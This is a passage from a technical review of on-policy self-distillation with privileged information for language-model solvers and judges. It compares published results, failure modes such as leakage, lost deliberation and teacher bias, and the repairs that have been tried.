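Qwen3 models, which most of these studies use, have a thinking mode in which they write out long reasoning before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode on for the teacher and off for the student's practice attempts, and other studies have done the same. The teacher writes nothing, but the setting changes its predictions for each next word. A control that removes the worked solution therefore still leaves a difference between teacher and student, and the student can learn from it.

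Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran this comparison with six versions of the solution to each problem, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran it at three model sizes. The table shows gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The teacher was always in thinking mode, and the student practised with thinking mode off. Zhang and colleagues' row is for a polished solution, which helped the most of the six versions.

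| Study | Student | Thinking at test | Gain with the solution | Gain without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.7B | On | 3.1 | 1.8 | +1.3 |
| *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Average of 1.7B, 4B and 8B | On | 2.7 | 1.9 | +0.8 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 1.7B | Off | 10.8 | 6.7 | +4.1 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 4B | Off | 22.3 | 13.3 | +9.0 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | 8B | Off | 23.8 | 24.7 | −0.9 |
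| Qiu and Agarwal | 1.7B | Off | −0.2 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Qiu and Agarwal | 4B | Off | 12.6 | 27.8 | −15.2 |
| Qiu and Agarwal | 8B | Off | 17.7 | 26.3 | −8.6 |

Wherever training with the solution helped, training without it produced more than half as much improvement. Anyone who compared only the student trained with the solution to the untrained model would have attributed the whole improvement to the solution.

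The studies disagree about the solution's effect. At 4B, it raised the score of Shrestha and Tessier's student by 9 points and lowered the score of Qiu and Agarwal's by 15. The two comparisons used different training problems and tests. Shrestha and Tessier trained each student once and chose its best checkpoint using two of the tests, while Qiu and Agarwal averaged three runs and always stopped at step 100. Stopping time could matter a great deal, because after 20 steps Qiu and Agarwal's students with the solution were ahead of the controls by 1.0 to 1.9 points at every size, although both groups were then below the untrained model.

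The result also depends on whether the student can think before answering at test time. When Qiu and Agarwal turned thinking on, the difference shrank to between −0.7 and +2.6 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from another family, the complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps when the student could think first. When the same students answered directly, those trained with the trace scored 10.6 points below the control.

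Qiu and Agarwal call the main effect "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the student learns to do with thinking mode off some of what the model could already do with it on. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. A judge that answers immediately could improve in the same way by learning from a copy of itself that reasons first, with no annotator involved.

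In mathematics, the closest equivalent of the changed-verdict test uses problems that the student can't solve unaided. Qiu and Agarwal trained each model for about 16 passes on problems it had failed in all 16 direct attempts. Afterwards, only 3.2% to 7.2% of direct attempts at those problems succeeded, across model sizes and whether or not the teacher had seen the solutions. Each set had only 11 to 60 problems, and training lasted at most about 30 updates, so longer training might have transferred more.

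### Solutions to the wrong problem

If the student learns something about a problem from its solution, a solution to a different problem should help less. The evidence on this is mixed.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the teacher's polished solution with one from another problem, cut to the same length, the student's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.8%. Swapping step-by-step outlines in a similar way lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The 95% intervals for both drops exclude zero, though each comparison is based on one training run. The student whose teacher saw polished solutions from other problems still gained 1.6 points over the untrained model, about as much as students whose teachers saw no solution.

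Shrestha and Tessier found the opposite when neither teacher nor student used thinking mode. In this setup only the text in the teacher's prompt can start the training, so the comparison is cleaner. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Student | Right solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.4 | 34.3 |
| 4B | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.6 |

The irrelevant solution was better by 7 to 10 points. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) likewise reports that self-distillation still works when the teacher sees a worked solution to a different problem. But when Shrestha and Tessier trained the two smaller models on science problems, students whose teachers saw solutions to other problems did no better on the three science tests than students whose teachers saw the right ones.

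Nobody has established why irrelevant solutions sometimes work better. One possibility is that the right solution pulls the student toward its wording, as Kara and Ersoy observed, while an unrelated one only gives an example of careful work. The kind of text clearly matters, since Shrestha and Tessier's 8B student scored 31.1% on one competition with an abstract hint for the right problem, compared with 61.1% with a full solution.

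*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares three kinds of material across five models, with teacher and student in the same mode. The untrained models averaged 49.6%.

| What the teacher saw | Change with attempts of 256 tokens | Change with attempts of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Right answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

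An unrelated solution did less harm than the correct answer alone. Whether the answer is correct may not matter. In a further test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% when the teacher saw correct answers, and 42.2% and 40.8% when the teacher saw two sets of wrong ones. A judge's teacher that sees only the winning letter is in a similar position, but a wrong letter would do direct harm because the letter is the verdict itself. A teacher model for mathematics can largely ignore a wrong answer while it predicts the steps of a derivation.

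The best evidence that giving the teacher a solution can help the student on new problems comes from runs in which both used thinking mode. Without the solution, these runs would produce no updates. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, ordinary self-distillation with a solution raised the student's accuracy on the training problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points, but after 100 steps in the main runs it had lowered accuracy on new problems by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Purified OPSD, a modified method that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, raised accuracy on new problems by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Qiu and Agarwal take this as evidence that targets informed by a solution can improve a student. A run with the solutions shuffled among problems would show whether each solution had to match its problem.

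### Splitting the teacher's signal

A cheaper approach would be to examine the teacher's predictions and work out which part of the signal comes from the summary. Shrestha and Tessier split the signal at each token into two parts. Let T be the teacher's distribution with the solution, N the teacher's without it, and S the student's. Then

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

They call the first part the reference direction and the second the recovery direction. "Recovery" here refers to abilities the model already has, not to the recovery rate. In the rice example, suppose the student, about to describe B's total, gives the word "wrong" a probability of 0.4. A teacher in thinking mode gives it 0.6, and the same teacher with the annotator's sentence gives it 0.95. The total push toward "wrong", measured as the increase in the natural log of its probability, is 0.87, of which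 0.46 comes from the sentence and 0.41 from thinking mode.

For the 8B model at the start of training, the solution accounted for 46% of the signal on mathematics problems and 39% on science problems. These figures come from projecting the reference direction onto the total. So the solution changed the teacher's predictions substantially, but it did not consistently improve accuracy in these runs.

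Shrestha and Tessier then compared each direction with the change in the student's own predictions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For the 8B student trained on mathematics, the similarity was 0.60 with the recovery direction and 0.38 with the reference direction. When they rebuilt both directions from other problems, the reference similarity was only 0.05 lower and the recovery similarity was 0.08 higher. The original similarities therefore do not establish that the student mostly learned to think and partly learned from the solutions.

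The part of the similarity that depends on the right solution poorly predicted how much the solution helped the student. It was largest, at about 0.40, for the 1.7B model trained on science, yet there the student trained without solutions did better on all three science tests than the one trained with them. Measuring the signal therefore can't replace training a second student. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' finding that an annotator's reason changes which criteria the teacher favours.

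### Does a solution make the teacher a better judge?

Before any training, Qiu and Agarwal also tested what the teacher could do when given a solution. One task was to solve problems that the model had failed 12 times. Another was to continue an attempt that contained a mistake and still reach a valid solution. The table gives success rates for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, in that order.

| What the teacher saw | Hard problems solved | Mistaken attempts rescued |
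|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 2.9%, 1.1%, 0.0% | 48.5%, 66.0%, 63.0% |
| Another problem's solution | 1.1%, 1.7%, 1.4% | 41.5%, 51.0%, 53.5% |
| Right solution | 40.5%, 64.2%, 58.6% | 74.5%, 88.5%, 88.5% |

The right solution helped greatly, and the shuffled one did not, so the teacher was using the solution's content. Some of that use was copying. In a blind check of the newly solved hard problems, a third of the answers closely reproduced the solution.

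In a third task, the teacher read an unfinished attempt and judged whether it contained an error so far, without solving the whole problem. Each model judged 200 pairs, each consisting of a correct opening and a longer portion of the same attempt that included a mistake. When given the solution, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the mistaken attempts, and at the two larger sizes it flagged fewer than it did without the solution. With the solution, it judged both attempts correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of pairs, which was not reliably different from its performance with the problem alone.

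Accuracy over all the attempts rose reliably only for the smallest model, by 5.75 points, and stayed below the 50% that a judge would get by approving every attempt. Accuracy was low partly because 3% to 21% of the responses contained no readable verdict and counted as wrong.

The token probabilities were not much better at separating good work from bad. Qiu and Agarwal checked whether the teacher diverged more from the student on incorrect attempts than on correct ones, and in most settings the AUC was close to 0.5. They also used the teacher's preferences to choose among four continuations of an attempt, starting just before a mistake. This raised the success rate by 5.7 points at 1.7B parameters but made no reliable difference at 4B or 8B.

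A teacher that has the right answer can therefore still fail to find the error in someone else's reasoning. Ye and Ng's judges improved far more when they were given a reference answer, but they scored finished answers, whose conclusions they could compare with the reference. A teacher that assesses a judge's rationale word by word has a harder task, because an unfinished argument has no conclusion to compare and may take a different route from the solution. Developers should check that the summary improves the teacher's verdicts before they train a student on them. They should not assume that a teacher with more accurate verdicts is also good at correcting a rationale.

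### How far the results apply to judges

The speech study provides the most direct evidence about judges, and its 17-point gain from the brief is more favourable to the summary. But that brief may have contained a stronger model's verdicts, whereas the mathematics teachers received solutions to problems they could often solve on their own.

The negative results are probably the best guide for a judge that mainly checks facts or arithmetic, since much of the gain there may be available without a summary. But longer thinking can't replace information from outside the case, such as annotators' preferences or later outcomes. If the student can learn general tendencies from that information, a control without it should fall further behind.

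The effect of a shuffled summary should also depend on what the judge outputs. Irrelevant text in the teacher's prompt can change how long a student writes, how often it reconsiders and which phrases it prefers, and each of these can affect its accuracy in mathematics. A shuffled summary should have less effect on a judge that outputs only a verdict, because it writes no reasoning that could change in these ways. A judge that writes a rationale first is more like the students in these studies. If its teacher also runs in thinking mode while it does not, that difference could improve the judge, as it did those students. Training with a shuffled summary would not be enough to measure how much of the gain came from the difference in mode. Measuring that would require a third student, trained with the same teacher and no summary.

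## How the method fails and what repairs have been tried

A teacher with a summary refers to text that only it can see, hesitates less than its student, favours one route to the answer and repeats any mistake in the summary. Distillation can pass all of these habits on to the student. Nearly all the measurements below come from models that solve problems or act as agents, so applying them to judges is an extrapolation.

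### Citing a summary that isn't there

Leakage occurs when the student writes as if it had seen a summary it was not given. For example, it might write "the annotator notes that B's total is wrong" about a comparison no annotator has read.

The averaging result may explain why the student picks up such phrases easily. Details from a particular summary tend to average out across cases, but a phrase like "the annotator notes" doesn't depend on what any summary contains. If the teacher begins a third of its sentences that way in every training case, the student minimizes its loss by doing the same.

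Penaloza and colleagues noticed this leakage while training agents. The KL divergence between teacher and student was consistently very high on a few words that referred to the privileged text, such as "hint". They added a penalty on how often these words appeared, but it made little difference to final performance. Leakage could still be harmful, because they scored agents on completing tasks, and an agent can book the right flight while its reasoning mentions a hint that doesn't exist. Measuring only a judge's accuracy could miss leakage in the same way.

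*GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) uses a keyword filter. The teacher answers questions with a source document in its prompt, and the student sees only the question. The student doesn't train on solutions that refer explicitly to the document. The filter would catch "according to the passage", but not an unattributed fact from the document.

That second kind of leakage may be common. Qiu and Agarwal audited the hard problems that their teacher solved with the solution in its prompt, and found that only 45.7% of the improved answers were self-contained. A student that imitated the rest would learn to assert steps it couldn't justify. *DAPD* (2026) describes students that behave as if the privileged information were still available, and perform worse as a result. Stein and colleagues point out that a teacher can recover from a faulty step by rereading the document, which the student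 doesn't have.

Leakage in a judge would appear as invented evidence. Pinterest's audit checked the teacher's rationales for this, before any student learned from them. Developers could test the student by editing a case. If they correct B's total to 750 grams and the judge still calls the total wrong, the judge's evidence doesn't come from the answer. Reading the rationales might not be enough, since raters in the speech study often preferred the more detailed rationale even when its verdict was wrong.

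### Lost deliberation

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" and "maybe" as they work, which can signal that a line of reasoning is going wrong. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and varied what the model saw when it answered.

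| What the model saw | Correct | Average length in tokens | Hesitation words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Correct solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model used about 5 hesitation words per thousand tokens when it saw the full solution, compared with 14 when it saw only the problem, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in hesitation.

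Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. They trained one version on answers the model wrote with the full solution in view, and the other on answers it wrote without the solution.

| Test | Before training | Answers written without the solution | Answers written with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
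| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the damage. But the answers written with access to the solution were also about a sixth as long as those written without it, and the missing steps may have hurt the student's performance as much as the missing expressions of doubt.

To isolate the effect of doubt, Kim and colleagues trained the same model by GRPO and penalised the ten hesitation words wherever they appeared. Each one received min(A, −0.5), where A is the usual credit for a token, so the model lost credit for the word even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This is causal evidence that suppressing the words reduces accuracy, although the penalty may also have removed the checks that usually follow them.

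A related paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned two models on their own correct answers, written under an instruction to express no doubt. The models' scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, or by two and four problems out of thirty. Robert and Qader warn that scores on a test this small can differ by up to fifteen points between random seeds, so this result adds little evidence.

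Scores also fell when the student learned from its own text. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered the DeepSeek model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO raised both scores slightly. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports relative drops of up to 17% across five models that reason at length before answering.

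Kim and colleagues tried two repairs, and both helped only partly. The first removed the reasoning from the teacher's solution, which made the drop smaller, but the student still scored below the untrained model. The second froze the teacher. When the teacher's weights moved even slowly toward the student's, a more confident student made the teacher more confident, which shortened the next round of answers further. Hübotter and colleagues had found slowly changing teachers slightly better than a frozen one on programming problems, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

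### Why gains on narrow tasks may not carry over

SDPO also makes answers shorter in chemistry and programming, but accuracy rises there. Kim and colleagues think the difference lies in how varied the problems are. The chemistry questions come from six main types. In the programming experiment, where SDPO beat GRPO, the training and test sets contained the same 131 problems, though the test included hidden checks that the model had not seen in training.

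They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, SDPO lowered scores most when the training set was smallest, and even a model trained on the full set of about 14,000 problems scored below the untrained model. Skipping checks seems to have little effect on scores for familiar problems but to lower them much more on new ones.

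In the rice example, a judge with this fault would label a total right or wrong without doing the sum. A judge that applies one criterion to similar items, like Pinterest's, might lose little accuracy. A general judge constantly has to handle new kinds of comparison, so its situation is closer to that of the mathematics experiments.

Hossain and colleagues showed that averaging over summaries the student cannot see makes its predictions less certain. But if every summary makes the teacher sound sure, averaging preserves that tone, and the student may sound more confident even as the probabilities it assigns become less certain.

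The closest evidence of lost deliberation in a judge is that the speech student called far fewer ties on timing than the listeners did. Gemini's labels also contained too few ties, so we can't attribute the shortage to lost deliberation alone. A more direct test would compare the judge's stated confidence with its accuracy before and after distillation, and count how often its rationale reverses an early opinion.

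### Teachers biased toward one route

Work on self-distillation often assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt behaves like an ideal improved version of itself. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) sets out to test this assumption. For a given limit on how far the model may move from its original distribution π, the ideal version is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp( R(y) / β ),

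where R(y) is the reward for answer y and β controls how costly it is to move away from π. Taking logarithms gives

log π\*(y | x) − log π(y | x) = R(y)/β − log Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore get the same boost, however differently they are worded. A biased teacher gives a bigger boost to the one that resembles its summary. Kara and Ersoy saw an example of this when a reference solution made nearly all the words of a correct attempt less likely.

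The bias reaches the student through the loss. A summary makes the teacher favour one route, so the teacher disagrees with the student wherever the student takes another, even when the student has made no mistake. The loss is largest at those points, and training moves the student toward a route that it may be unable to find without the summary. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) describes such targets as a mix of steps that the student could reach by itself and signals that depend on knowing what comes later. Yu and colleagues raise a similar concern about shortcuts that depend on the privileged input.

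*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined the word at which teacher and student disagreed most in failed attempts. That word was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. Replacing it with the teacher's choice still rescued 9.9% of attempts when the student continued from there, and 13.3% when the teacher did. Changing that word can therefore improve the rest of an answer, but the words with the highest loss in a judge's rationale may not be the faulty ones.

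The harm seems to grow with the length of the reasoning. In *SIPO* (2026), adding a KL term toward a single teacher that knew the answer made GRPO's reward fall throughout training on mathematics. The best checkpoint averaged 42.6, against 57.3 for GRPO alone. On science questions and tool use, where answers are short, the same addition scored 71.2, slightly above the 70.4 of SIPO's own method. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes the gains in mathematics as inconsistent, even though the approach succeeds elsewhere. This evidence suggests that a judge that writes a few sentences before its verdict is at less risk than one that reasons for thousands of tokens.

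One repair is to use the reward to choose which answers to reinforce and the teacher only to adjust the credit for each word. In *SIPO*, this avoided the collapse with a single teacher but scored 56.7, slightly below GRPO. A version that contrasts the model's predictions under different privileged contexts, and applies the result to every attempt, reached 59.4.

*I-SDPO* (2026) limits when the teacher is used. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the student's attempts fail, so even a biased teacher is useful there. Once some attempts succeed, the rewards show which ones to reinforce, and the teacher's bias can interfere with learning. Restricting distillation to the earlier phase averaged 70.3% on science questions in four fields, 4.6 points above SDPO and 13.6 above GRPO. The experiments used one model and one benchmark.

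A biased teacher could help a judge for only a short time. A judge that guesses between two answers gets all eight attempts wrong only 0.4% of the time, so it almost always produces a correct verdict to reinforce. By this reasoning, distillation would help mainly on comparisons that the judge consistently gets wrong, where extra attempts don't produce a correct verdict.

This bias might lead a judge to apply a fixed set of criteria. If most annotators' reasons mention correctness, the student might start every comparison with correctness, even when comparing poems. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports a similar narrowing in solvers. The teacher scores attempts while seeing a sampled correct answer, and the trained student's attempts become so alike that generating more of them barely raises the chance of a correct one.

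Judges trained with Hong and colleagues' position mask kept a wider range of criteria than judges trained with plain self-distillation. Without a count for the untrained judge, though, this doesn't show how many criteria distillation removed.

### How a mistaken summary becomes a habit

The damage from mistaken summaries depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever program the annotator calls more robust. If a random tenth of the annotators' reasons name the wrong program, averaging lowers the student's probability for the right one only to 0.86, so it still chooses correctly. If annotators always mistake length for robustness, the student learns to give the longer program a probability of 0.95. Because the student is used without the summaries, its users can't read the mistaken sentence and question it.

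Some errors in the summary do little harm. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) compared three kinds of summary for a four-billion-parameter mathematics model. Scores on AIME 2024 were 77.3 with a correct solution, 76.9 with another model's unverified reasoning and the correct answer, and 76.8 with the answer alone. But all three summaries gave the right final answer, whereas a judge's summary that names the wrong winner makes the training target wrong.

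### Agreement among the teacher's samples

Stein and colleagues had no verified answers to train on, so they used agreement as a sign of reliability. The document gives their teacher relevant facts, but the teacher can still reason badly from them. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The teacher reads the document and writes eight solutions.
2. If fewer than four reach the same final answer, training skips the question.
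3. Otherwise, the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
4. The student trains on the solutions that reach this answer and pass the keyword filter.

With g_i = 1 for a question that passes the agreement test and e_ij = 1 for a solution that passes the other checks, the main loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j g_i e_ij Σ_t log π_θ( y_ijt | q_i, y_ij,<t ),

where q_i is the question, y_ijt is token t of solution j, and N is the number of tokens that remain.

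Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 551 questions raised its accuracy on 50 held-out questions from 46% to 62%, a gain of eight questions. Another model's answers served as the reference. On four public mathematics tests, scored by the majority answer from eight attempts, the average rose from 20.2% to 35.4%. Fine-tuning on final answers alone cut held-out accuracy to between 10% and 12%.

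Training on all the teacher's solutions, without the agreement test, produced an accurate teacher but a much weaker student. Stein and colleagues say the test removes solutions that depend on the document, but it isn't clear why, since eight solutions that copy the same passage will also agree. When they built the dataset, Stein and colleagues had also dropped questions on which fewer than five of eight answers agreed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on unscreened questions.

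The threshold would have to change for a pairwise judge. With only two possible verdicts, at least four of eight samples always agree, so every comparison would pass. If developers required seven of eight samples to agree, a teacher that guesses at random would pass 7% of the time, and one that gives A a probability of 0.9 would pass 81% of the time. A strict threshold would also discard near ties, so the student would learn mostly from clear cases and might become more overconfident.

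Agreement among samples can't expose a wrong summary. If the annotator wrote that B won, all eight samples may choose B. Summaries from different sources would give a better check, and HelpSteer3 has reasons from at least three annotators for each comparison. *AVSD* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in self-distillation by balancing the signals that several kinds of privileged information share against those specific to one kind. A judge's developer could keep only the comparisons on which teachers given different annotators' reasons agree, though this would also discard comparisons on which annotators' preferences really differ.

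### Keeping only critiques that help

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, developed on-policy critique distillation for supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors. A weak model may be unable to solve a problem or judge the answer, but it may still notice a missing condition. The strong model answers, the weak model writes a critique, and the strong model revises its answer. Training keeps the critique only if

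h = r_out × r_rub = 1,

where r_out is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and r_rub is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The strong model then acts as its own teacher with the surviving critique in its prompt. Jin and colleagues report that this improves the strong model over successive rounds.

They also tested how much the quality of a critique matters without any training. A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answers of a 14-billion-parameter one. Where such critiques existed, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The larger model reused each selected critique for all its attempts at a question. In the table, a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

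| Critique | Science, 4 attempts | Science, 16 attempts | Following instructions, 4 attempts | Following instructions, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 83.8% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| A new one for each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| Best | 80.3% | 92.4% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Random | 72.2% | 87.4% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| Worst | 68.2% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% |

On science questions, the model scored more than six points lower with the worst critiques than with no critique when it had four attempts. On instruction tasks, scores rose by about nine points even with the worst critiques, so the chance to revise probably accounts for much of the benefit there.

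Using the filter requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, but the method is meant for problems that supervisors can't check. Each comparison used to train a judge usually has a human label, so a developer could keep an annotator's reason only if the teacher reaches the labelled verdict after reading it. However, a reason that names the winner would nearly always pass, and if the label is wrong, the mistaken reason that came with it would pass too. Removing the sentence that names the winner first would make the check more informative, because the teacher would then have to reach the verdict from the explanation.

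## Giving the judge the summary at test time, or having it predict one

A distilled judge has to work without the information its teacher had. Developers can instead show that information to the judge for every verdict, use the informed judge only to train another model, or train a model to write the missing text. Most of the evidence on the first two approaches concerns judges, but the main study of the third trained models that answer science questions.

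### Graders that see the solution

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave a judge extra information that the models whose answers it compared did not have. They call this information privileged for this reason, although the judge has it for every verdict. They did not train any models. The judge reads a prompt, two responses and an added section that can contain a worked solution, rating guidelines, search results or a description of an image. It analyses both responses, then picks one or calls a tie.

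RewardBench, the first of three tests, has 2,985 prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images, and about five people rated each pair of responses. For the third test, human experts judged 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The score on the last two is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's, which has a maximum of 1.

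| Test | Judge | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all prompts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| RewardBench, all prompts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat prompts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.5% | 77.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat prompts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Vibe-Eval | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.578 |
| Vibe-Eval | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.275 | 0.638 |
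| Olympiad mathematics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.71 |

These levels are the target for a distilled student, but Zhou and colleagues did not train one, so the recovery rate is unknown. All the judges are models from 2024, and a stronger judge might gain less.

The RewardBench gains came from very little information. For each group of ordinary chat and safety prompts, Gemini Pro wrote guidelines from 20 rated responses, and the judge used them for the whole group. For the hard chat and reasoning prompts, the researchers wrote one guideline by hand. The rated responses came from the groups the judge was tested on, which may have inflated its accuracy. When guidelines apply to every case, developers could leave them in the judge's prompt at test time instead of distilling them.

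On Vibe-Eval the most useful information was specific to each question. A reference answer alone raised Gemini Pro's correlation to 0.571, compared with 0.346 for an image description and 0.317 for a guideline that a correct response may be concise. The guideline alone barely changed Gemini Flash's correlation, but adding it to the reference answer raised the correlation from 0.492 to 0.571. A judge probably has to know which response is correct before it can apply such a guideline.

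The gains may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. The people who rated the Vibe-Eval responses also saw the reference answers, which favours a judge that sees them. On the Olympiad problems, a program that only checked final answers reached a correlation of 0.60, so much of the informed judge's performance may come from comparing final answers.

A more capable judge doesn't necessarily make up for missing material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On claims that had to agree with a source text, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it (chance is 0.5). Including the source doesn't have to make the prompt much longer, because a judge given only the most relevant 11% of it still found 98% of the errors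 it found with the full text.

The same study shows that a reference answer can make a judge less precise. For news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge given nothing. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A news story has many good summaries, and a judge may treat differences from the reference as errors.

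### When the supplied text is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to mark answers against the reference they received. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions, measured as agreement with the supplied reference, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

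GPT-5's tendency to follow the reference helps when the reference is right and the model's own knowledge is out of date, but it also means GPT-5 would repeat almost every mistake in a reference. GPT-4o did not reliably correct the mistakes either. Across the judges, scores fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference, because judges often rejected those answers. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test.

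Incomplete references cause a different error, in which judges reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that marked 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a plausible but irrelevant document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

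Errors of this kind affect only the cases that have faulty text, and someone can correct the text and run the judge again.

### An informed judge that only trains another model

Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, wanted a model to reason better in languages such as Swahili and Bengali. They had English solutions to their training problems but few in the other languages. Their method, SP3F, first trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on machine translations of the English solutions. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, and a judge that sees the English solution supplies part of the reward.

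For each problem x, the model writes eight responses. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compares every pair and chooses the response closer in meaning to the English solution y\*. The judge's reward for response y_i is its average win rate against the other seven:

r_judge(y_i) = (1/7) Σ_(j≠i) P(y_i beats y_j | x, y\*).

The total reward adds three automatic checks, each worth 0 or 1, for a correct answer, the right format and the right language. The win rate can still distinguish between responses when all of them have the wrong final answer. It also gives a usable ranking when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

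The table shows the percentage of correct answers across 18 languages. The last row is the developer's own fully trained version of the model, which used about eight times as much data.

| Training | Average | Word problems | Harder mathematics | Reading | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated solutions only | 21.7 | 33.7 | 26.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| With automatic checks | 57.8 | 65.3 | 44.5 | 68.2 | 53.1 |
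| With automatic checks and the judge | 61.9 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 67.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.9 | 66.4 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 48.2 |

The judge added about four points on average. All of the gain was in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, and scores on the other two tests fell slightly.

Sutawika and colleagues also measured how much the English solution helped the judge itself. They took responses with right and wrong final answers and, in two of the tests, swapped the answers but kept the reasoning. The judge had to pick the reasoning that came from a correct response.

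| Final answers in the pair | Judge with the solution | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Both right | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The solution helped most when both final answers were wrong and made the judge slightly worse when both were right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge without the solution was still told it would get one, which may have confused it.

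The judge's improvement had little effect on the model it trained. In a separate comparison, a model trained by the informed judge averaged 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for one trained by the uninformed judge. Adding a judge therefore seems to provide most of its benefit even without the English solution, though a difference of about one point can't be measured reliably without repeated runs.

This arrangement avoids the main difficulty of distillation because nobody needs the judge after training. But training takes a lot of compute. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and the judge reads each pair in both orders, so each problem requires 56 comparisons. Training for 500 steps with 32 problems per step requires almost 900,000 comparisons.

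### Training a model to write the missing rubric

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, used distillation to predict a rubric. Their method, rubric-conditioned self-distillation, has two stages:

1. **Learn to write rubrics.** A student sees only a question x and writes a rubric r. A teacher that also sees the reference answer y\* gives a target at each token of that rubric.
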